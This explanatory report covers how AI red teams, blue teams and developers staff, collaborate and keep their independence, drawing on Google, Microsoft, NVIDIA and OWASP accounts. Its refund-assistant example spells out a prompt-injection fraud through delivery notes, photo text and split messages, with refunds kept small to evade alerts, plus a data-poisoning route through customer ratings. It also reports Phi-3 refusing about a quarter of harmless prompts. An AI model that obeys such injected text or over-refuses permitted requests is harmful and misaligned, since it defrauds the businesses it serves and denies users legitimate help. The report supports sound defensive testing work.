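# Red teams and developers in AI testing: staffing, collaboration and independence

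## What are red teams, blue teams and development teams in AI testing?

An AI red team is a group of people who attack an AI model, or a product that runs on one, to find its flaws before anyone else does. The organisation that owns the system permits the attacks and usually employs the team. A blue team defends the system by building safeguards, watching for attacks and fixing known flaws. A development team trains the model or builds the product around it.

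To attack an AI system well, a red team has to learn how the system works, and the people who know are mostly its developers. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the testing as often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". Red teams may therefore spend months or years beside the people whose work they attack. In 2003, advisers to the US defence department were already asking whether military red teams still act as attackers under those conditions.

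### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The term "red team" came later, during the Cold War. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a Google report (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), quotes the writer Micah Zenko, who dates the term to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon was using simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate strategic decisions. Blue was the United States, and red was the Soviet Union and by extension any adversary. RAND's researchers had played such games before the term caught on, and *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) recommended them partly as a way to test a strategy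 before real events did.

Playing Red was hard because the player had to choose as a Soviet commander would, not as an American would in his place. One naval detachment did this professionally at the US Naval War College. CIMSEC's *Being “Red”*, an account of the detachment's work, describes players who ran short of time during a game and relied on their own military judgement about what the Soviets would do. They worried afterwards that better information had been available.

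Computer security took up the practice in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same work. The task was more concrete than in the war games, because the team had to get into a particular network or building as a real intruder would. From early on, the attacks were also meant to help the defenders. NIST's definition of *red team* includes demonstrating both the impact of a successful attack and "what works for the defenders".

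"Blue team" is also ambiguous, and NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* gives two definitions. Under one, the blue team defends a network against mock attackers while a neutral white team referees. Under the other, it works with a customer to find weaknesses in the customer's network and recommends fixes, often before any red team arrives. People in that second role look for flaws much as red teamers do, but they don't act as an enemy.

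Red teaming can also have a wider meaning, covering almost any organised challenge to an institution's thinking. NDU Press (2017), reviewing Zenko's book, noted that his definition includes simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis, whereas the more common one is limited to seeing a problem from the adversary's side. Majumdar and colleagues favour the wide version for AI. They call red teaming a collaborative process, object to treating it as a hunt for clever "gotcha" results, and want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team throughout a system's life. They offer no measurements to support this approach, but anyone who accepts their argument will not see closeness between the teams as a problem in itself.

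### Why the roles blur in AI

In August 2023, thousands of people signed up at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to test eight large language models, which are AI systems that reply to text with text. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes challenges such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a (fake) credit card number. Participants attempted these challenges by typing messages to the models and didn't have to break into anything.

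A "flaw" in AI can be a security flaw, where an outsider steals the model or gets access to restricted data, or a safety flaw, where the system gives a harmful answer to someone who simply asked a question. A network engineer can usually tell whether an intruder got in, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judgement about what the product ought to do, and the developers have often made that judgement. After a workshop in December 2024 with participants from universities, government and companies, CSET (2025) reported that the definition of red-teaming is "fuzzier" in AI than in cybersecurity and that there is no settled view of what it means to "break" a model. Most participants agreed that the work involves adversarial methods, though some red teamers and researchers dispute even that. CSET also describes a common exercise in which testers are told what the model is not supposed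 to do and then try to make it do those things. This is a sensible way to start, but it means that someone other than the tester has decided which failures to look for.

The roles of developer and defender also blur because of where the defences are. A company protects an ordinary network by surrounding it with firewalls, access controls and staff who watch the logs. Much of a language model's protection is inside the model itself, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. The person who trains the model therefore also builds its main defence, and a red teamer who asks that person how the model works is asking a defender. This is an inference from how the technology works, and the overlap will be larger in some companies than in others.

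### What each team would do with a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website. A language model reads the customer's messages, looks up the order and decides whether the shop's refund policy applies. It can refund up to £50 itself and passes larger refunds to a human.

The development team chooses the model, trains it further on old customer conversations, writes its standing instructions and connects it to the order database and the payment system. The blue team sets the £50 limit, keeps the logs and builds an alert that goes off when one account receives several refunds in a day. At a small company, the same two engineers might do all of this.

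The developers will also attack their own work a little, and Google distinguishes this kind of testing from red teaming. Fabian and Crisp, who at the time led Google's red teams and its strategic response work respectively, reserve "red teaming" for an end-to-end simulation in which the team plays an attacker with a specific goal in a specific scenario. They use "adversarial testing" for smaller-scale tests of the separate parts of a complex system, such as searching for prompts that make a language model produce bad results. They assign this testing to the engineering teams that build the products, and they want red teaming to supplement it. They acknowledge that other authors use the terms differently. By Google's usage, most of what happened at DEF CON would count as adversarial testing.

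In adversarial testing of the refund assistant, an engineer might send the model by itself two thousand versions of a plea for a refund on an order past the deadline. Some are angry, some are tearful, and some claim to come from the shop's manager. She counts how many the model grants, changes the instructions and runs the set again.

The red team starts from a thief's goal: take £1,000 out of the shop without anyone noticing. Its members open thirty accounts and place small orders. They discover that the assistant reads the delivery note attached to each order, so they write in the note that a supervisor has already approved a refund. They keep every claim under £50, which means no human looks at it, and they spread the claims over the accounts so that the alert stays silent. No single part of the system need be badly made for this to work. The model was too trusting of a text field, the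 limit applied to each refund and not to the total, and the alert looked at accounts one at a time. An engineer who tests the model alone would find the first of these weaknesses at best. (Fabian and Crisp describe a cousin of the delivery-note trick, in which a fraudster hides text in an email to instruct an AI filter to classify it as legitimate.)

In the same week, the red team might report that the assistant, when a customer asked how to get a stain out of a shirt, recommended mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. This is a finding even though nobody attacked the system and the shop lost no money. Google's AI red team likewise reports findings across security, privacy and abuse, and combines security expertise with knowledge of machine learning to do so.

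The boundary between testing a system and improving it is harder to maintain after the red team reports its findings. CSET draws it strictly, holding that red-teaming measures security and does not improve it. Google gives its AI red team a broader role, which includes using results to improve the detection of attacks and giving defenders practice at responding to them. Fabian and Crisp call Google's long-standing security red team a "sparring partner" for the defence teams. This is the company's account of itself, but the comparison is fair, because a red team can help defenders while still attacking them in earnest.

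### Drift

A red team may gradually take on defensive duties, adopt the developers' assumptions or soften its findings. These changes have no standard name, so this report uses "drift" as a working term for any of them. One can happen without the others.

Drift in duties is the easiest to see. The tester who got past the refund alert knows best how to repair it, so the blue team asks her to write the new version. She then maintains it, because she is the one who understands it. A few months later she spends most of her week on alerts, and in the next test she is checking her own work.

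Drift in thinking leaves fewer traces. The shop's developers believe the danger lies in the chat window, because that is where they put their filters. The testers sit with them, hear this every day and become very good at finding new wordings for chat attacks, but they stop looking at delivery notes, product reviews and uploaded photographs of broken goods. This drift is hard to detect because their reports are as full and critical as before, and attacks that nobody thought of do not appear in any log.

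Drift in candour affects the findings. Suppose a tester rates the delivery-note flaw as severe, and the developer at the next desk points out that launch is on Friday and that a real thief would probably never think of it. The tester then lowers the rating to moderate, moves the flaw to a list for later, or mentions it informally and leaves it out of the report.

A team can have one of these problems without the others. Some testers spend all week writing filters and still tell the head of product that the launch is a mistake. Others have never worked on a defence, but their findings stopped surprising anyone long ago.

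The word may be new in this use, but two of the three forms have close relatives in the military literature. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report to the US defence department, lists typical causes of red team failure. A team could lose its independence because the bureaucracy "captured" it, or because the team tried to guess what its sponsor really wanted. Both tend to make a team less candid. A team playing an adversary could also portray its own side's culture instead of the adversary's. This is close to drift in thinking, although an AI tester absorbs the outlook of particular colleagues rather than that of a whole nation. The list is based on the task force's review of red teams inside and outside the department and on its members' own experience. It gives no figures for how often each failure occurs, and it predates AI red teaming.

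The same list includes the opposite failure, in which a red team has too little contact with "blue" and becomes what the Defense Science Board called "just another sideline critic". The board described the problem as managing a trade-off between independence and interaction, so the remedy for drift can't simply be to isolate the red team.

### Purple teaming is something else

Red and blue teams sometimes work together, which security people call purple teaming. The most precise rules for it come from finance, where European authorities have banks undergo simulated attacks on their live systems. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 (European Union, 2025) defines purple teaming as a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team. The same article defines the blue team as defenders who are "not aware" of the test, so the collaboration comes after the secret part of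 the test.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows open cooperation between the red and blue teams during the attack phase only as a last resort, for example when the defenders have discovered the test and it can no longer be concealed, or when continuing the attack might disrupt an important service. The tested bank's control team must propose the cooperation, the test manager must approve it, and everyone must agree beforehand on its scope, start and end. The attack phase is otherwise confidential and lasts at least twelve weeks. No later than ten weeks after it ends, the two teams hold a joint exercise to go over weaknesses the test exposed, attacks the red team could not try and repairs the blue team is considering. The guidance adds that purple teaming is not meant to replace the red team's attack. The Dutch central bank's *ART Purple Team Guide*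 (2026) also places the collaboration after the red team phase.

At the online shop, a purple exercise might take two days, starting after the red team has finished its unannounced attack and handed in its report. The testers and engineers replay the thirty accounts one by one and check whether a revised alert catches them. On the third day, the testers go back to planning attacks that the engineers know nothing about. With drift, nobody approves a plan for the joint work, and the testers don't go back to planning secret attacks. A purple exercise can also turn into drift if the engineers find the testers so useful that they keep asking them back and nobody sets an end date.

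## Which skills does an AI red team need, and how does pairing supply them?

The thief's attack on the refund assistant requires knowing both how fraudsters spread small claims over many accounts and that a language model may obey an instruction it finds in a delivery note. In a 2023 Help Net Security interview, *Google’s AI Red Team*, Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, said an employer would struggle to find anyone able both to break into computer systems and to poison models (tamper with their training data so that they misbehave later). But a company can get the same result by pairing people who each have one of the two skills.

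Google had recently announced an AI red team alongside its older security red team, and Fabian led both. He said the teams often worked on exercises together and picked up ideas and skills from each other. He couldn't discuss real exercises, so he gave a fictional example. The security red team compromises an employee and gets into Google's internal systems. The AI red team then puts a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can set off later. The exercise needs both teams because the AI specialists would have had no way in alone, and the security specialists might not have known what to change once inside.

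The two kinds of specialist also work at different speeds. Fabian said that a tester in a traditional exercise can usually try to exploit a possible weakness right away, but that an attack on a machine-learning system often needs more research first because the known attack may exist only in theory. A pair therefore has to plan for one partner waiting on the other. Having one person lead both teams presumably helps, since nobody has to negotiate with another department for staff.

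### How much machine learning does an attacker need?

In 2023, Fabian stressed the need for a deep and detailed understanding of machine learning. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, still want security and AI expertise combined whenever possible, but they call a strong attacker mindset the most critical asset and say that most red teams already have it. They say many attacks don't require a PhD, and give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will read. They compare attacks on AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing things, because more and more of them consist of persuading a model to break its rules.

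Both statements can be true, because the attacks differ. Planting a backdoor during training takes specialist skills, while a good liar with no technical education might talk the refund assistant into a refund. How much machine learning a team needs to know therefore depends on what it attacks. Brunner, Fabian and colleagues at Google and DeepMind made a similar division in their DEF CON talk, *AI red teaming tradecraft*. They thought a classic red team might be enough for an interface through which other programs use a model. They wanted classic red teaming, machine-learning red teaming and adversarial testing together for a product with a model built into it, such as the refund assistant.

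The same talk lists three ingredients of a machine-learning red team: expertise in machine learning, an attacker mindset, and machine learning deployed in production. The third is a condition rather than a skill, since the team needs something real to attack. The four speakers came from different backgrounds. Fabian used to be a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. Thomas Brunner had researched attacks on machine-learning systems, Sarah Hodkinson worked on the ethics of misuse, and Mikel Rodriguez had helped lead AI red teams for the US defence department. At DeepMind, Rodriguez led a team called "ReBl", for red/blue.

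### Who is on the teams

NVIDIA describes its AI red team as a mix of offensive security professionals and data scientists. It matches skills to phases of a test. Existing security teams can probably handle reconnaissance and ordinary software vulnerabilities, machine-learning researchers can handle weaknesses in the model, and responsible-AI teams can handle harm and abuse. NVIDIA prefers to put these people on the same team or on adjacent teams rather than hand each phase to a separate department.

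NVIDIA calls the resulting gain in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". As evidence, it cites traditional red teamers who have contributed to academic papers and data scientists who have earned CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that people learned each other's trade, though it comes from the company itself. It is weak evidence of effectiveness, because it doesn't show whether mixed teams find flaws that separate teams miss.

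Microsoft's AI red team came to need different skills from those it had hired for. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team in 2018, according to his column for SC Media, or in 2019, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). At first it attacked machine-learning systems much as security teams attacked everything else, imitating hostile states and other sophisticated intruders. When GPT-4 arrived, the attacks the team had developed no longer worked on large language models. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team's tool "broke", and that it had to retool completely and rethink what red teaming an AI system means.

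The team also had to imagine a new kind of attacker, whom its members call a "teenager with a potty mouth", because many important attacks on language models came from curious users with spare time and no expertise. The team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. It remains separate from Microsoft's cybersecurity red team, but Pete Bryan, its technical lead, says the two work together increasingly closely because AI agents, which act through software as well as produce text, combine the risks each team knows.

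Google's AI red team gets some of this wider expertise from colleagues in other departments. Fabian and Rosenblatt list threat intelligence from Google's Mandiant unit, research from DeepMind, and the work of a Trust and Safety team that does its own red teaming for abusive content. In an interview in *The Prompt* (Venables, 2023), Google vice president Royal Hansen also mentioned joint work between the AI red team and Trust and Safety on preventing content abuse. Microsoft, by contrast, hired a psychologist into its red team. Neither company has published a comparison of how well the two approaches work.

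OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has drawn up a general list. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) names seven essential competencies:

- the architecture and deployment of generative AI
- adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models
- prompt engineering and the analysis of how language models behave
- security and penetration testing
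- social science and ethics
- risk assessment and threat modelling
- technical writing and communication

Two people will rarely cover all seven. OWASP asks organisations that are just starting only for AI engineers, cybersecurity experts and, if possible, someone from ethics or compliance. The list is a judgement by practitioners and doesn't rank the skills, but a case in the guide shows why it includes the less technical ones. A red team tested a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot by asking for the legal blood alcohol limit in both Japanese and English. When asked in English, the chatbot based its answer on the laws of English-speaking countries, which was wrong for a driver in Japan. A tester who spoke only one of the languages could easily have missed this, even with expert knowledge of computer security or AI.

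In practice, red teams have varied far more than those on the list. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes teams whose members ranged from subject experts to randomly sampled community members to language models. The time, access and computing power available varied with the kind of team.

### What security and AI red teams each lack

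In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They draw on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages of an attack better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component. The review counted publications, so working teams may be less one-sided, and Google and NVIDIA say theirs are.

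According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams most often lack a realistic idea of the attacker. Some researchers study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, without considering whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. AI red teams also tend to lack agreed rules for disclosing what they find, and many of their tools are research code that nobody maintains. Cyber red teams have had decades to solve these problems.

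Cyber red teams lack experience with failures that have no single cause and may have no fix. A programmer can often fix an ordinary vulnerability with a small code change, but researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them) for over a decade without much progress toward a fix. A security tester who moves to AI therefore has to get used to recommending layers of protection around a model that will stay vulnerable.

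A tester also needs some statistics. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security company, told CSO Online that the same attack on an AI system might work once in 100 attempts, or 90 times. Suppose it works once in 100 and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly conclude that the system is safe. If she tries it 100 times, she has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of seeing it succeed at least once. She needs roughly 300 attempts to reach 95%, and a thief with thirty accounts can make that many in a weekend.

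According to Sinha and colleagues, some people think it is a mistake to merge AI red teaming with cybersecurity, because AI differs in kind from other software and cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* goes further, describing the retrofitting of existing security teams for AI as inadequate and potentially dangerous. It recommends dedicated teams and says that many successful AI red teamers are artists, writers or curious hackers who are good with language.

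Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers exploit whichever weakness is easier, whether it lies in the AI or in the software around it. I find no good counterargument in cases that involve an attacker.

 

The reply is weaker in the case of the customer who asked about a stain and got a recipe for poisonous gas, because nobody attacked the system and people don't learn chemistry by working in network intrusion. For such cases, Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

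### Four ways to combine the skills

An organisation can give a tester the missing knowledge in at least four ways. The durations and costs below are estimates based on the nature of the work, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | How long it lasts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security specialist and a machine-learning specialist work as a pair inside the red team | Each learns the other's methods of attack | As long as both stay on the team | Two scarce salaries, and idle time when an exercise needs mainly one skill |
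| A tester works with a model developer | The tester learns how this system works; the developer learns how an attacker looks at it | An afternoon to a few weeks | The developer's time, often shortly before a launch |
| A tester or developer rotates into the other team | The person who moves learns the other job by doing it | A few months | A gap in the home team and a slow start in the new one |
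| A domain expert joins for one test | The red team learns what would cause real harm; the expert learns how the model behaves | Days or weeks | A fee, time for briefing, and knowledge that leaves with the expert |

Google and NVIDIA describe pairs or mixed groups inside the red team. Their members know a lot about attacking AI in general, but they didn't build the product, so they still have to learn how it works. They can experiment from outside, read the documentation or ask a developer.

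OWASP says good partnerships with the developers of the model and its uses are essential, and recommends regular meetings with the main groups involved. Brunner and colleagues advise red teamers to embed early in research and to understand the teams that implement mitigations. A developer who has watched an attack can start fixing the problem sooner. But a tester who learns from a developer may also adopt the developer's assumptions.

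Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft don't describe rotation in these accounts, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A developer who spends three months on the red team will plan attacks, see most of them fail and write up the rest. This teaches him more than an afternoon of questions, and he returns to development in the habit of looking for attacks. A tester who joins the developers learns why they leave certain flaws unfixed, but afterwards she shouldn't test anything she helped to build.

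Whether to hire a domain expert or borrow one depends mostly on how often the subject comes up. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that his team had tested more than 100 generative-AI applications, and at that volume a bioweapons specialist may well have steady work. The online shop needs a chemist for perhaps two days, to review what its assistant says about cleaning products.

### An afternoon with the refund assistant's developer

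Suppose a tester on the shop's red team is planning the team's next exercise with the developer who trained the refund assistant. She comes from network security, while the developer has never attacked a system himself.

She first asks him to draw every route by which text reaches the model. He draws the chat window, the order record and the refund policy, then adds the photographs of broken goods that customers upload, because a separate program extracts any writing in them. For each route she asks who can write there. Customers write the account name, gift message and delivery note in the order record, though the record looks like the shop's own data. The red team has already exploited the delivery note. She writes down two ideas: an account whose name is an instruction to the assistant, and a photograph of a broken mug in a box marked "refund approved by supervisor".

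The developer then explains that his team trained the model on old customer conversations and adds new ones every month, choosing those that customers rated five stars. He thinks of the stars as a measure of quality, but she points out that a thief can give five stars too. Someone could order and return goods a few hundred times, use the same odd phrase just before each legitimate refund, and give every conversation five stars. After the next round of training, the model might associate the phrase with refunds. The developer doubts that a few hundred conversations would be enough, but he knows he can check by training a copy of the model on a doctored set and comparing the two models. This is the kind of poisoning Fabian had in mind. A machine-learning specialist on the red team could have proposed it in general terms, but wouldn't have known that the developer's team uses star ratings to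 choose training data.

The shop also has a filter, a smaller model that checks each chat message for signs of manipulation. The tester asks what the filter doesn't check, and the developer says it skips order records and text from photographs. It also checks messages one at a time, so an instruction split across four innocent-looking messages might get through. The developer adds that he has only tried the filter in English.

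They review the tool permissions next. The assistant can look up an order and issue a refund, either to the original card or as shop credit to the account in the chat. The tester asks what stops it from giving one customer credit for another customer's order. He says the standing instructions forbid it. When she asks what happens if the model ignores them, he realizes that the payment system checks the amount but not who placed the order. The only safeguard is the instructions, which the model usually follows.

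Finally he opens the list of known weaknesses that nobody has had time to fix. One is that the assistant stops reliably applying the refund deadline in very long conversations. He had filed this as a minor quality problem because hardly any customer writes that much, but a thief would do so to get a refund.

They now have seven ideas, counting the split message and the foreign language separately, and the tester ranks them by how much effort they would take a thief. Claiming credit for a stranger's order comes first. The shop's order numbers run in sequence, so the attempt takes five minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Poisoning comes last because it takes weeks and the thief would have to guess how the shop selects its training data. Beside each idea, she notes whether an outsider could have worked it out without the developer's help, because someone will later have to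 judge how likely the attack is.

### Skills for building an automated attacker

By 2026 Google was advising red teams to build their own attacking AI agent, which takes a skill that neither half of the original pair necessarily had. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, expects criminals to hand more of their attacks to AI agents, and recommends building one to prepare the defenders. Defenders need to know, for instance, whether relying on a human to read an alarm is too slow against an agent.

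Fabian suggests building the agent in stages. The team first automates one isolated piece of its manual work, such as reconnaissance or lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others). Each later exercise adds another such module, or "subagent". An orchestrator, a program that coordinates the modules, then connects them so they can carry out a whole attack. Fabian thinks a handful of operations would be enough to produce a robust system. He has long experience of the work, but this is a forecast, and he reports no results from such an agent.

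Building a red-teaming agent takes software engineering and someone who can tell a real break-in from the agent's mistaken report of one. The builders must also set limits on what the agent does. Fabian and Rosenblatt say Google's red teamers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages, must never touch real customer data, and must keep a detailed log. A human tester can learn those rules in a morning, but for an agent, someone has to build them into its permissions and check that they work.

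Automation might also ease the shortage that led Google to pair people. Fabian observes that AI already gives less skilled attackers abilities that only elite groups used to have. One inference is that a machine-learning specialist with a good agent could perhaps do some routine hacking without a partner. But in Fabian's account, not all attackers will be equally willing to use agents. Ransomware gangs and others who attack in volume have good reason to use them because they can tolerate a clumsy attempt. Attackers who have chosen one target carefully are more reluctant, because an unpredictable agent could get them noticed and make them lose access that was hard to get. A red team still needs people who can hack by hand to imitate those attackers.

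## What does an organisation gain when testers and developers work together?

The afternoon with the refund assistant's developer took half a day of his work and gave the shop seven ideas for attacks. Whether that time was well spent depends on what happens to the ideas. People who favour close working expect testers to report findings while the design can still change, and developers to reproduce and fix flaws more easily. They also hope to apply lessons from one product to others, pass problems without a simple fix to researchers, and teach developers to anticipate attacks. Companies have measured how much harder some models became to attack after testing and retraining, but the only evidence for most of the other gains is the companies' own statements.

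### Findings while the design can still change

The shop's payment system checks the size of a refund but not who placed the order. If a tester had asked about this while the developers were still designing the connection to the assistant, the developers could have added the check by changing a diagram. Now they have to change a payment system that is in constant use.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start even earlier, when someone first proposes an AI system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, the red team would check that the plan includes monitoring and controls, so that nobody has to add them later. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI companies for testing systems they have already built. Here too, they rely on argument alone.

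Microsoft began testing for Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, before it had a mature product. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an association of AI companies, dates the start to October 2022, when Microsoft learned of the new model. More than 20 specialists from across the company, in fields including law, policy, engineering and security, probed the raw model without any Microsoft safeguards. They also gave a few national-security experts access and interviewed them about the risks in their field. They aimed to find as many kinds of failure as possible, decide which needed further investigation and begin early mitigations.

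The second round began as Bing Chat matured. More than 50 specialists now attacked the product with its safeguards in place. In weekly sprints, they tested priority features and risks, wrote up the results and worked with the measurement and mitigation teams so that those teams could use the results in their next steps. The specialists already had a list of risks from the raw model, but they still found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them. It concluded that it had to test both the model and the product, because many risks depend on how people will use the model.

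The weekly cycle suited the short schedule. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team and colleagues, dates Bing Chat's release to February 2023. That was about four months after Microsoft learned of the model, so a single report at the end would have left little time to change anything.

Microsoft also used the testers' examples as seeds for larger test sets, which can show how often a failure happens. Microsoft says the sprints were no replacement for that kind of measurement. The Frontier Model Forum account doesn't include the resulting numbers, or how many flaws testers found, developers fixed and Microsoft left in place at launch. The account is good evidence that findings reached people who could still act on them, but it doesn't show whether Bing Chat was safer than it would have been after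 one late test.

OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 testing, in the same collection, has the same gap. OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts, who tested early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still in development. It reports that it reduced risk in many of the areas they identified, but that some risks remained.

### Reproducing a flaw and fixing it

Some flaws are easy for testers to hand over to developers. In one operation, Microsoft's AI red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could reach internal resources by uploading a specially made video file. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. They could probably have done this from a written report, since anyone who follows the steps can reproduce the attack.

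Harmful answers are harder to hand over to developers. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a red team that has found a prompt that produces one still doesn't know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to work again, and has little idea why it worked. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful, unless the company has a detailed policy. Their red team ran into the first problem when it tested an image generator for gender bias, using prompts about secretaries and bosses that didn't specify the person's sex. A single picture of a male boss shows very little, so the testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

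I expect conversation between testers and developers to help most when a failure is hard to reproduce. A developer who receives only the report "the assistant recommended mixing two cleaning products" may try the question five times, get five safe answers and close the report. If the tester is available, she can tell him which version she used, how many attempts she made and what the customer had said before. He can search the training conversations for similar advice. The tester doesn't have to write the fix. Microsoft, for example, asks its AI red team only to identify risks and gives product teams the resources to develop mitigations.

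The argument for this benefit is based on how the technology works and on practitioners' experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations, but they don't report what share of the flaws developers reproduced or fixed.

### Other products and harder problems

The delivery-note trick should worry anyone at the shop who connects a language model to a text field that strangers can fill in. If the shop has a second assistant for suppliers' invoices, its developers should check the invoice's comments box. They may never read a report about refunds, but a tester who works with both teams can tell them about the trick.

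In his interview with Help Net Security, Fabian said that Google routinely applies lessons from a red team exercise to all products that can benefit, as well as to the one it tested. Fabian and Crisp also say that when a red team develops a new technique, it should try it on systems it has already tested. Neither source includes the number of products Google has repaired this way.

Experiments provide some evidence that models share flaws. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. When the researchers replayed a collection of its attacks on other versions of GPT, the attacks worked on earlier GPT-5 models much more often, in some cases almost twice as often. In a separate experiment, they trained an attacker against nine models and found that attacks that had beaten one model didn't always work on the other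 eight. So a flaw found in one model is a good reason to test another, but the other model may not share it.

Some flaws have no simple fix. Fabian told Help Net Security that when the red team finds one, it works with Google's research teams and writes up its attacks as stories, which help attract attention and investment. In the meantime, ordinary measures such as restricting access and checking inputs and outputs can reduce the risk.

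Research on prompt injection offers one sign of this cooperation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a design called CaMeL, which treats the model as untrusted and puts the protection in the system around it. The CaMeL paper has ten authors, including a D. Fabian, presumably the red teamer Daniel Fabian. This suggests that attackers and researchers work together on hard problems, though it doesn't show that a red-team finding started the project.

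### Learning to expect attacks

Developers who have watched a few attacks might stop building the flaws that make them possible. One goal Fabian and Crisp set for Google's AI red team is to help developers understand the main risks. They report that its exercises helped the company anticipate some of the attacks it later saw on AI systems. They call the early signs "highly successful" but give no figures or examples.

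Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that, after an exercise, Google's red team compares its activity log with what the blue team detected and missed. If Google published the share of attack steps that defenders noticed in each exercise, outsiders could see whether that share rises. Improvement among developers is harder to measure, because a flaw that someone thought to avoid never appears in a report. Such improvement could be the most valuable gain from working together, but it has the weakest evidence.

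### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "performative" unless someone tracks the findings, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. Microsoft built such a process for Phi-3, its family of small language models. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the process as a "break-fix" cycle with five stages.

An AI company's training team might choose a version of its model as a release candidate because it did well on safety benchmarks. In this example, the version will also write a phishing email if someone leads up to the request gradually. The training team gives it to the company's AI red team, whose testers play two kinds of attacker. The low-skilled attacker simply asks for harmful content, in a single message or over several turns. The intermediate attacker disguises the request with a simple code,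 uses a publicly available jailbreak, or starts with harmless questions and escalates. Software automates much of this, and the testers check its scoring by hand. They try the gradual approach themselves and get the phishing email.

The finding then goes into a list of vulnerabilities, together with weak benchmark results. To address them, the training team creates example answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimisation). The team mixes these with public safety datasets and ordinary training data so that the model stays useful. After training, it runs the benchmarks again, picks a new candidate and sends it back to the red team for another attack. Microsoft repeated this process several times.

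Microsoft then tested the Phi-3 models before and after the cycle on a set of prompts that the red team had used. On average, the models produced 75% less harmful content afterwards. The comparison was between models with and without safety training, so the 75% includes the effect of the public datasets, which Microsoft could have used without any red team. Microsoft also says that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but it doesn't report results for a model trained in one round.

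Safety training may have made the Phi-3 models too cautious. XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, contains 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts, but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Its predecessor, Phi-2, refused 1.5% and 0.4%. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4%, so a model can refuse most harmful prompts without also refusing a quarter of the harmless ones. A red team that counts only harmful answers would miss these unnecessary refusals, but developers who also track usefulness can catch them.

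The red team in this case worked independently of the safety-training team. It chose its harm categories from a company-wide standard, and these didn't necessarily match the categories in the training data. The two teams exchanged models and findings, but nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that they sat or planned attacks together. Any benefit from the cycle is therefore evidence for repeatedly exchanging findings, which doesn't require teams to work nearly as closely as pairing does.

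Bullwinkel and colleagues, several of whom worked on Phi-3, recommend such cycles more widely because a mitigation can introduce a new risk that a single round of testing would miss. They think purple teaming, in which attack and defence go on continually, "may be more effective" than one round at raising the cost of an attack. They don't expect the cycle to end, because researchers have shown that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. The practical goal is to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker.

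### When the attacks become training data

Suppose the shop's red team collects 300 delivery notes that trick the assistant into giving a refund, and the developers train it to ignore them. If it now resists all 300, it may have learned never to take instructions from delivery notes, or it may have learned only to ignore notes with the words "supervisor" and "approved". The score would be the same in both cases, so the shop will find out which it learned when a thief writes a new note in different words.

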